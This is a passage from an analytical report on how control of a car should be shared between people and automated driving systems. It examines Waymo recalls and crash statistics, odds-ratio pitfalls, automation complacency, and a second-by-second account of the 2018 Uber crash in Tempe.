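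Waymo's diagnosis was probably right but incomplete. Its engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in such incidents, which implies that some had happened before the increase. Correcting the new prediction method would not prevent incidents like the earlier ones.

### Planning: floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove in. The current carried the car into Salado Creek (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). A competent human would have stopped before the water and turned back, although people misjudge floods too.

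The system had detected the danger, but not how deep the water was. Cars generally lack equipment for measuring the depth of a puddle, the Georgia Tech researcher Glen Chou explained in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026). The planning software therefore had to choose under uncertainty. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, L the harm from entering deep water and c the cost of a needless stop, the car should stop whenever

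p > c / L

If entering deep water is a thousand times worse than a needless stop, the car should stop when the chance of deep water is above one in a thousand. But on a fast road, a needless stop can cause a rear-end crash, so the chance of deep water must be higher to justify stopping. This may be why the defect concerned roads with higher speeds, though Waymo did not give a reason in its filing.

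Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain without changing how the cars make decisions. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This works only if someone knows in time where the flood will be. A month later, an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, according to the company's statement to CBS News, reported in *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*.

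In the same storm, another Waymo repeatedly drove the journalist Rachael Knudsen through flooded streets and then left her stranded. Waymo sent a human driver to take her home and suspended service in six cities. In November, several of Waymo's cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, the company paused its Bay Area rides before the storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

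These pauses are a crude form of traded control, in which people do all the driving throughout a storm. But the company also withdraws its cars from streets they could have driven safely.

### Action: braking near a school

The last step is limited by brakes, tyres and the time available. On 23 January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its system had detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Blad reported that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

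If both slow by 7 metres per second every second, the gap between 14 mph and 6 mph means that the robotaxi reacted about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human would have. That is a real advantage, but Waymo's comparison assumes that the human would also have been travelling at 17 mph. A car travelling at 15 mph, with the same reaction time and braking as the robotaxi, would have stopped before reaching her. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car outside a school might already have slowed to 15 mph. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools, including their speed, so the main error, if there was one, may have been in the planning.

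### The same error across a fleet

Cars that run the same software will tend to make the same errors in similar situations, whereas the commuter who drives too fast in fog does not pass her misjudgement on to other drivers.

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

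Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. Three of its cars later entered the same closure on US Route 101, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

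A single outside event can also stop many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars halted in the middle of streets. In April 2026, at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

Events that stop many cars at the same time, such as power cuts, are a problem for any system that relies on remote helpers. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars needs help for one minute in every thousand, at unrelated times. On average, three cars need help at any moment, and ten helpers can usually cope. If a power cut stops 300 cars together and each needs a minute of help, the last car waits about half an hour. A person in each car could respond immediately, although a robotaxi's passenger may not be able to drive.

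Software updates can also change a fleet's behaviour overnight, as the school-bus fault showed. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested to Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" for their safety records after major updates. Companies that did this would rarely drive enough miles between updates for a firm comparison with human drivers. But if safety records make no allowance for updates, people may decide who should drive based on software that the car no longer runs.

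Shared errors also have advantages. Waymo took 12 days to send its school-bus correction to the whole fleet, and nobody can correct millions of human drivers so quickly. Repeated errors are also much easier to predict than a driver's glance at her phone. Once engineers know that the software fails at roadworks, they can keep the car away from roadworks or have it hand over to a person well in advance. But until someone discovers the pattern, every car with the fault remains on the road.

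### Undetected failure

A system can request help only if it detects a problem, such as a broken sensor, a low confidence score or the approaching edge of its operational design domain. In an undetected failure, the system's own checks find nothing wrong, so it does not issue a takeover request, contact a remote helper or try to reach a minimal risk condition.

The Tesla crashes in which no alert sounded are the clearest examples of errors the system did not detect. The school-bus fault is another, because the system calculated that moving off was correct. Cruise's car detected the collision but misclassified it, and did not detect that mistake. In the San Antonio flood, by contrast, the system had detected possible deep water, so a simple rule could have made the car stop or call for help.

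Undetected failures are hard to eliminate because the software that checks for problems often depends on the same information as the software that drives. A camera image of thick fog can look like an empty grey road. Recognition software can also give a wrong label a high confidence score, especially when an object is unlike anything in its training data.

More sensitive checks also raise more false alarms. Suppose, in another invented example, that fog or glare impairs the cameras in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A sensitive detector catches 95 of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the clear ones. Only 9% of its roughly 1,094 alarms are genuine, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. A stricter detector raises false alarms in 0.1% of clear minutes, so about 41% of its alarms are genuine, but it misses 30 of the impaired minutes, compared with five for the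 sensitive detector. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its own counts of this kind and for a description of any trade-offs that resulted from Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking.

Failures are also often hard to predict from the surroundings. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that about 95% of the cases in which automated vehicles crash or disengage are routine for humans. His estimate was informal, but it supports the idea that human and machine errors are complementary. If machines fail in scenes that look ordinary to people, a rule that hands over control in bad weather or complicated traffic will miss many of the failures.

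Undetected failures are particularly dangerous in conditional automation. If the car mislabels the police officer with high confidence, it will not issue a takeover request. The commuter would understand the scene if she were watching, but she may be reading her email.

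## Who is safer in which conditions?

In the imaginary drive, the commuter fails in the fog and the machine at the spilled load. On real roads, the conditions in which each fails may be less distinct, and the case for sharing control depends on each being the safer driver in some conditions.

Comparing the safety of human drivers and automated systems requires crash counts and mileage for both, broken down by condition. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage, so most of the evidence concerns its cars. They have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in every crash type, hour and city with enough driving to compare. Any conditions in which people do better are probably too rare or too specific to show up in those categories.

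### Waymo's record by type of crash

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas, sorting crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and that single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

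Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The human benchmark uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, and covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. The human and Waymo rates both include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

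| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideswipes and other lateral crashes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
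| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. It had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Single-vehicle and intersection crashes fell most. In these crashes, a driver has usually run off the road, misjudged a gap or failed to look. Front-to-rear crashes fell least, and in most of them another driver runs into the robotaxi. In the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for crashes between human drivers is 1, because each crash has one driver who strikes and one who is struck.

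For two types of airbag crash, the difference between Waymo and the benchmark could be due to chance. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes, compared with the 13 expected from the benchmark, and 19 secondary crashes, compared with the 30 expected. The driver of the struck car may matter less in these crashes, since a robotaxi can do little about an oncoming car that crosses the centre line.

### A check by the insurers' institute

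Waymo's employees wrote the company's studies. The closest thing to an independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. It uses the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, excluding duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes in which a person was driving the automated car. That left 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024.

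Most of the reported crashes were trivial. Companies had to report any contact that might have caused damage, whereas people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company branding on the car. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, even with the doubtful cases included.

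Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The mix of cities doesn't explain the gap, because Waymo's rate is still 67% lower when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city.

By type, the results resemble Waymo's own:

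- Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did, though this rests on two crashes.
- Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the interval stretches from 65% less to 3% more.
- Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent, and side-on and angled crashes 61% less frequent.
- Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent. Waymo had only three, and the interval runs from 62% less to 269% more.

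In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was also 3% higher than human drivers'. It had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, so its true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Neither exception has lasted. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports an injury-crash rate 84% below the local benchmark, and the larger data set shows far fewer cyclist injuries than human drivers would have caused.

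The study is not fully independent. The mileage comes from Waymo, the companies wrote the crash descriptions, and two of the three researchers have helped Waymo's staff write guidelines for such comparisons. Judging what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this is perhaps their main limitation. But a company can't easily hide a crash that sends someone to hospital, and although the two methods have different weaknesses, their results point in the same direction.

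### How much the benchmark matters

The studies agree less about the size of the effect because they compare automated cars with different human crash rates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71, more than five times as high. In Phoenix, the two figures are much closer, at 1.33 and 1.95, and the correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole gap.

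In San Francisco the same correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains most of the remaining factor of 3.6. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is better in principle, because a car in a crowded centre meets more hazards per mile, but it makes the result depend heavily on a model of local risk. Using the insurers' figure with the same correction puts Waymo's latest rate in San Francisco about 64% below the human rate, compared with the 90% that Waymo reports.

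Waymo concedes that the correction is uncertain because it is a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

National averages are an even worse benchmark because fatal crash rates vary by city and type of road. Human drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a summary of two company studies. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, the fatal crash rate on ordinary streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways. A robotaxi that avoids freeways would therefore look less safe than it is when compared with an average that includes them.

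Comparing crash rates for human drivers and robotaxis can mislead when the units differ. The national figure of one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles counts crashes, whereas a robotaxi fleet's record counts each of its cars involved in a crash. The fair comparison is therefore with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes, about 3.3 per million miles in 2022, according to Waymo.

Robotaxis also travel empty for part of the day, so some of their crashes have nobody inside to injure. Almost half of Waymo's cars in the insurers' sample had no occupants. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes cause injury. Empty travel can't explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much.

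Whether Waymo appears safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo's record with that of New York's ride-hail drivers. They found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but 1.5 times the rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death. Miller (2026) objects in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one crash makes up a third of the statistical case against Waymo. In that crash, a person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo.

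Excluding that crash only from Waymo's count would be unfair, since New York's drivers also get hit while waiting at lights. The comparison's main weaknesses are that a rate based on about three crashes could easily be half or double the true one, and that the two groups drove in different cities. But professional drivers are a reasonable group to compare with. If they are much safer than average, replacing them with robotaxis saves fewer lives than the usual figures suggest.

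No one can yet compare deaths either, because fatal crashes are too rare. At the human rate in the insurers' data, 271 million miles would produce only about six. The same data contain no fatal crash for Waymo in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

### Crash rates by the hour

Human crash rates vary more by hour than by almost anything else a car could easily detect. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a paper written for Waymo, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined 2023 crash records with hourly traffic volumes from the data company Inrix for the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average rate on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times that rate at weekends. The ranges span different places and crash severities.

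The researchers then compared Waymo's 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 with human driving at the same places and times:

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate against the matched human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

For the first two types, Waymo's rate was significantly lower in every block of hours. For serious injuries, it was significantly lower from midnight to 4 a.m. and, on weekdays, from 8 p.m. to midnight. The other blocks had too few serious crashes to tell whether the rates differed.

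Waymo's cars compare better with human drivers when the comparison accounts for time of day, because the share of their driving done overnight is four times the human share. Human drivers with the same mix of places and times would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the average driver. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than such drivers would have been, and that 189 of the avoided crashes (53%) would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

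Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers by day as well as at night, so these results don't support a split in which the machine drives at night and the person by day. If a car's owner wanted to drive by day anyway, a machine that took over only between midnight and 4 a.m. would prevent few crashes. Those hours account for 1.5% of human mileage, so even at five times the average crash rate they account for only about 7.5% of crashes.

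The many drunk and tired drivers on the road at 2 a.m. raise the average crash risk for that hour. A sober nurse driving home from a late shift may be little more dangerous then than at noon. A rule that decided who controls the car by time of day would treat her the same as a drunk driver.

### Dusk and turns: what an odds ratio can show

One well-known study appears to have found ordinary conditions in which people do better than automated systems, which the Waymo comparisons lack. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 Californian crashes of cars with Level 4 systems to five crashes of human-driven cars that happened at the same place or within five miles, on the same type of road, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day. They then estimated which features distinguished the automated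 car's crash from its five matches.

The odds ratios stood out for two conditions, at 5.25 (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79) for dawn or dusk and 1.99 (1.42 to 2.78) for a turning car. According to the abstract, crashes of automated cars occur more frequently than those of human-driven cars in these conditions, by those factors.

The study can't support that reading, because it compares crashes with crashes and has no mileage for the automated cars. It shows how each side's crashes are distributed across conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that people and machines each drive the same number of miles by day, and also the same number at dusk.

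| | Crashes by day | Crashes at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 |
| Machines | 10 | 50 |

odds ratio = (50 / 10) / (100 / 100) = 5

Automated driving systems have 90% fewer crashes than human drivers by day and 50% fewer at dusk. Because their advantage is smaller at dusk, their odds of crashing at dusk rather than by day are five times those of human drivers. A manager who took this odds ratio to mean that the systems are more dangerous than people at dusk would have people drive every evening, which would double the number of crashes at dusk.

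Waymo's published totals are a real example of this. Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of its roughly 182 injury crashes, compared with 169 of about 1,023 in the human benchmark. The odds ratio is 4.7, although Waymo has about half as many of these crashes per mile as the benchmark. They make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes because its rate for other types is much further below the benchmark.

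An odds ratio is still informative when something else is known. If both sides divide their miles between day and dusk in the same way, then:

odds ratio = (human rate / machine rate by day) / (human rate / machine rate at dusk)

In the example, this is 10 divided by 2. The machine is therefore worse at dusk only if the odds ratio is larger than its advantage by day. Waymo's overall advantage is about 3.1 to 1 in the insurers' study and about 5.6 to 1 in its own injury figures. An odds ratio of 5.25 would make the machine 1.7 times as dangerous as a person at dusk if the insurers' figure is used, but slightly safer than a person if Waymo's is used. So the result would matter if it were sound and applied to Waymo's driverless cars.

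There are several reasons to doubt that it does. The raw figures point the other way, with dawn and dusk accounting for 4.9% of human drivers' crashes in the full data set but only 3.5% of automated cars' crashes. The comparison isn't clean, because the automated figure also includes Level 2 cars. But if the 3.5% share holds for the matched sample, the estimate of 5.25 is based on only about 19 crashes.

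Matching can legitimately reverse a raw difference. But Abdel-Aty and Ding matched on time of day, which accounts for most of the difference between dusk and noon, so their estimate compares crashes at similar clock times in different light. At 6:30 p.m., it is light in June and dark in December. The estimate may therefore reflect the season, or who filled in the reports, since companies report the automated crashes and the police record the human ones.

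A person was driving some of the automated cars when they crashed. In the full data set, 67 rear-end crashes involved a Level 4 car running into a human-driven one, and in 72% of them the Level 4 car was in manual mode. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not report removing such cases from the matched sample, so some crashes counted as automated may have been due to human error.

The result for turning is even weaker evidence for preferring a human driver. With an odds ratio of 1.99, the automated system would still be safer than a person in turns even if its advantage were only 3.1 to 1, the insurers' smaller figure, provided that both turn equally often. Robotaxis may turn more often because they circle to collect passengers.

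Later data also show few of the most dangerous turning crashes, in which one vehicle turns across another's path. Jang used a language model to classify crash reports from all the companies that file them, and found that these collisions' share of driverless crashes was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human crashes. This too compares shares of crashes rather than crashes per mile, and the model's labels for this type can't be checked directly. But the result agrees with the 96% fall in intersection injuries per mile in Waymo's figures.

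Both turning results could be right. If a robotaxi hesitates halfway through a turn and the car behind hits it, Abdel-Aty and Ding would count a turning car, whereas Jang would count a rear-end crash. (Jang attributes the disagreement partly to Level 2 cars in the earlier study and to matching on turning, but the matched sample contained only Level 4 cars and the matching did not include turning.)

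The same caution applies to results that favor automated cars. Abdel-Aty and Ding report an odds ratio of 0.335 for rain and suggest that radar works better in rain than human vision does. But if a company keeps its cars off the road on wet days, they will have few crashes in the rain, however badly they would drive in it.

### Where a person may still be the better driver

None of these studies identifies an ordinary category of driving in which people crash less per mile than Waymo's cars. The apparent exceptions (Austin, cyclists and dusk) rest on few crashes or on the wrong kind of comparison. This is evidence against giving a person control at certain hours, in certain cities or at certain types of junction, at least in a Waymo.

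The evidence leaves out large parts of driving. The main comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo's cities in these data get almost no snow. No study here gives rates in fog or heavy rain, and the insurers' sample contains only two Waymo crashes on wet roads. Waymo also suspends service in some storms, so the data lack miles on which a human driver might have done better or might also have crashed.

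The comparisons are also a poor guide to how safe a good driver is because, as Teoh and colleagues point out, the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. To match Waymo in the insurers' data, a person would have to crash about a third as often as the average. Removing distraction alone would cut the average rate by about a third, on the rough calculation from the filmed crashes, but still leave it well above Waymo's. Removing drink, fatigue and speeding as well would narrow the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

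A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, compared Waymo's claim rates with those of all drivers and those of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have lower claim rates than older cars. Waymo reports 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than the newer cars. Newer cars have better safety equipment, however, so the second comparison is a better test against that equipment than against careful drivers.

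Human drivers are most likely to have an advantage in rare scenes, but that advantage may not show in an overall crash rate. Suppose that a confusing scene, such as an officer waving traffic across a solid line, occurs once in 100,000 miles. A machine has an injury crash in one such scene in 100, and a person in one in 10,000, so the person is a hundred times safer there. Yet over 271 million miles, these scenes would account for only 27 of Waymo's 182 injury crashes. Those 27 would be spread across several crash types and all hours of the day, and the machine could still look far safer than a person in each category.

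In that example, a person who took over perfectly in every confusing scene would prevent 27 crashes, or 15% of the machine's total. The insurers' study allows a rough real-world estimate. It classed the Waymo car as the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in 10 of the 64 crashes. A human partner who corrected only the machine's own errors could have prevented at most those ten, or one for every five million miles. A skilled driver might also have avoided some of the crashes that other people caused. But she would have had to avoid adding errors of her own, and the average human driver has about 20 police-reported crashes every five million miles.

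Crash counts miss errors that don't cause a collision. Streetsblog USA (2026) objected in July that they leave out robotaxis that pass school buses, block emergency vehicles or stop in bicycle lanes. People usually handle a stopped school bus or a flooded street correctly, and when an automated system gets one wrong, the result is often a near miss or a stranded passenger. A separate measure, such as violations per thousand encounters with a school bus, would show whether people do better, but it would require counting both violations and encounters for human drivers and automated systems.

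Remote workers advise Waymo's software in some situations, so the company's published crash rates reflect both the software's driving and the effects of that advice, good or bad. These workers may already be helping in some of the situations that people handle better than software.

### One company's record

Waymo's results apply only to Waymo's cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco, where Cruise ran a competing driverless service until October 2023. It found that Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate, while Cruise's was significantly above it. A rule giving control to automated systems there would therefore have reduced crashes with Waymo's software and increased them with Cruise's.

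Cruise and Waymo also differed in the kinds of crash they had. Among crashes in driverless operation that were serious enough to count, 29% of Cruise's were side-on collisions and 12% happened while a vehicle was reversing, compared with 17% and 2% of Waymo's, according to Teoh and colleagues. These shares don't show which company was safer, for the same reason that an odds ratio doesn't. They do suggest that the two systems had different weaknesses, so knowing where one system fails would be a poor guide to where another will.

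Pooling the companies' data doesn't solve the problem, because most of it comes from the largest company, Waymo. In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, 79% of the driverless crashes involve Waymo. Under a stricter definition of driverless, 455 of 456 do. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other companies, or even for Waymo in new places.

All of these cars are robotaxis or test vehicles. Cars at Levels 2 and 3, in which an owner and a machine might share the driving, use different sensors and software. Their safety also depends on what the person does while the machine is driving.

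## How well do people supervise a machine that drives?

Partial automation relies on a person who isn't driving to notice the machine's errors and correct them in time. Companies that test automated cars put a paid operator in the driver's seat to do the same, and workers in distant offices help driverless cars in some situations. If people supervised well, many of the machine errors described earlier would do little harm. But supervisors often look away, and some fail to act even when they are looking straight at the hazard.

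### Why watching is harder than driving

Decades before carmakers sold cars that steer themselves, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operator. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes the rest as an arbitrary collection of tasks, which usually includes watching for failures and taking over when one happens.

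People are bad at watching when little happens. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments in the 1940s and 1950s that even a highly motivated person can't stay visually attentive in such conditions for more than about half an hour. Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, recommends that anyone planning to rely on a human driver in an emergency consider this first. Driving by hand requires constant small corrections, which keep the driver's eyes on the road. Partial automation takes over those corrections, so the driver only has to watch.

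A supervisor who notices a failure still has to know what to do. She needs to understand the current situation, including which lanes are free, and that takes time. She also needs skill, which comes from practice. Colyer explains that the person who takes over in an unusual situation should be more skilled than an ordinary operator, yet automation gives her less practice. The problem is smaller for car owners than for plant operators, because most owners still drive themselves around town. But someone whose car does all the motorway driving gets little practice at motorway emergencies.

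People supervise a driving system less carefully as they come to trust it, and their trust understandably grows because a year without a failure feels like proof of safety. A year of driving is too little to show that the system could manage without a supervisor. If a system has gone n miles without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile (at 95% confidence). After 12,000 miles without a failure, roughly a year's driving, the system could still fail as often as once every 4,000 miles. The average human-driven car is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles.

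The effect on safety depends on two quantities:

failures that nobody corrects, per mile = f × m

Here f is the number of failures per mile that need the driver to step in, and m is the share of them that the driver misses. Suppose one system has such a failure every 100 miles, and its wary driver misses one in 1,000. Another has one every 10,000 miles, but its trusting driver misses one in ten. Both cars have an uncorrected failure every 100,000 miles, so the second is no safer even though its system fails a hundredth as often.

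These figures are invented, and nobody has measured m for drivers across such a range. But researchers have found that people detect failures less reliably in systems that seldom fail, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Psychologists call this decline in monitoring "automation complacency" and have found it in air traffic control and aviation as well as in cars.

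### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how much it helps to make drivers keep their eyes on the road. In three test-track experiments, a total of 106 drivers supervised a car that drove reliably but not perfectly. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

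Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes either.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers crashed because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The drivers saw it but did not understand that they had to act.

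The share might be lower on a public road. People on a test track may assume that the experimenters won't let them get hurt, and a garbage bag hardly justifies an emergency stop. But the experiments show that drivers can watch the road without being ready to act, and a camera tracking their eyes would not have detected the problem.

### How owners use partial automation

Field studies suggest that better systems lead drivers to pay less attention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, who compared two generations of a system from the same carmaker. Drivers spent considerably more time on other activities with the later generation, which could steer for longer without interruption.

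In 2025, Mueller and colleagues studied everyday driving with systems that require hands on the wheel. On average, drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. A system's design or marketing seems to affect what owners believe about it. In a 2024 survey from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the share of owners comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another.

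None of this proves that partial automation causes more crashes. Drivers may wait for quiet stretches of road to use their phones, and a short glance away is less dangerous in a car that holds its lane than in manual driving. Crash rates would settle the matter, but federal data don't include the mileage needed to calculate them. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes with partial automation, but not the miles driven with the system on. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that carmakers report both.

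The crash counts are incomplete too. Ford did not learn of one of the two fatal crashes described below until two weeks after it happened, when its staff read a post by the driver on an owners' forum. Knowing the mileage would not be enough for a fair comparison either, because Ford allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways, which are safer per mile than ordinary streets whoever is driving.

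### The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber intended the system to drive by itself on mapped routes, but it was still under development, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the system driving.

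The table combines the car's data with video of the operator, both from the NTSB.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
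| 4.2 | Changes the label to a stationary vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to a stationary bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
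| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle directly in the car's path, too late to steer around it; holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left |
| 0 | | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

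Uber's system detected the pedestrian early enough but never recognised that she was crossing the road. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators had reported seeing them.

Uber had designed the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without exceeding its deceleration limit of 7 metres per second squared. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

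The one-second delay probably mattered, because the car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. Police had found that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. If it had braked fully at once, it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at a much lower speed.

An attentive driver would have had an easier task. When the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Allowing 1.5 seconds to react, the stopping distance is

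20 × 1.5 + 20² / (2 × 9) ≈ 52 metres

The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But this operator was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

Uber had removed other protections that might have saved the pedestrian. Five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system drove, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system prevented a collision in 17 of them and slowed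 the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

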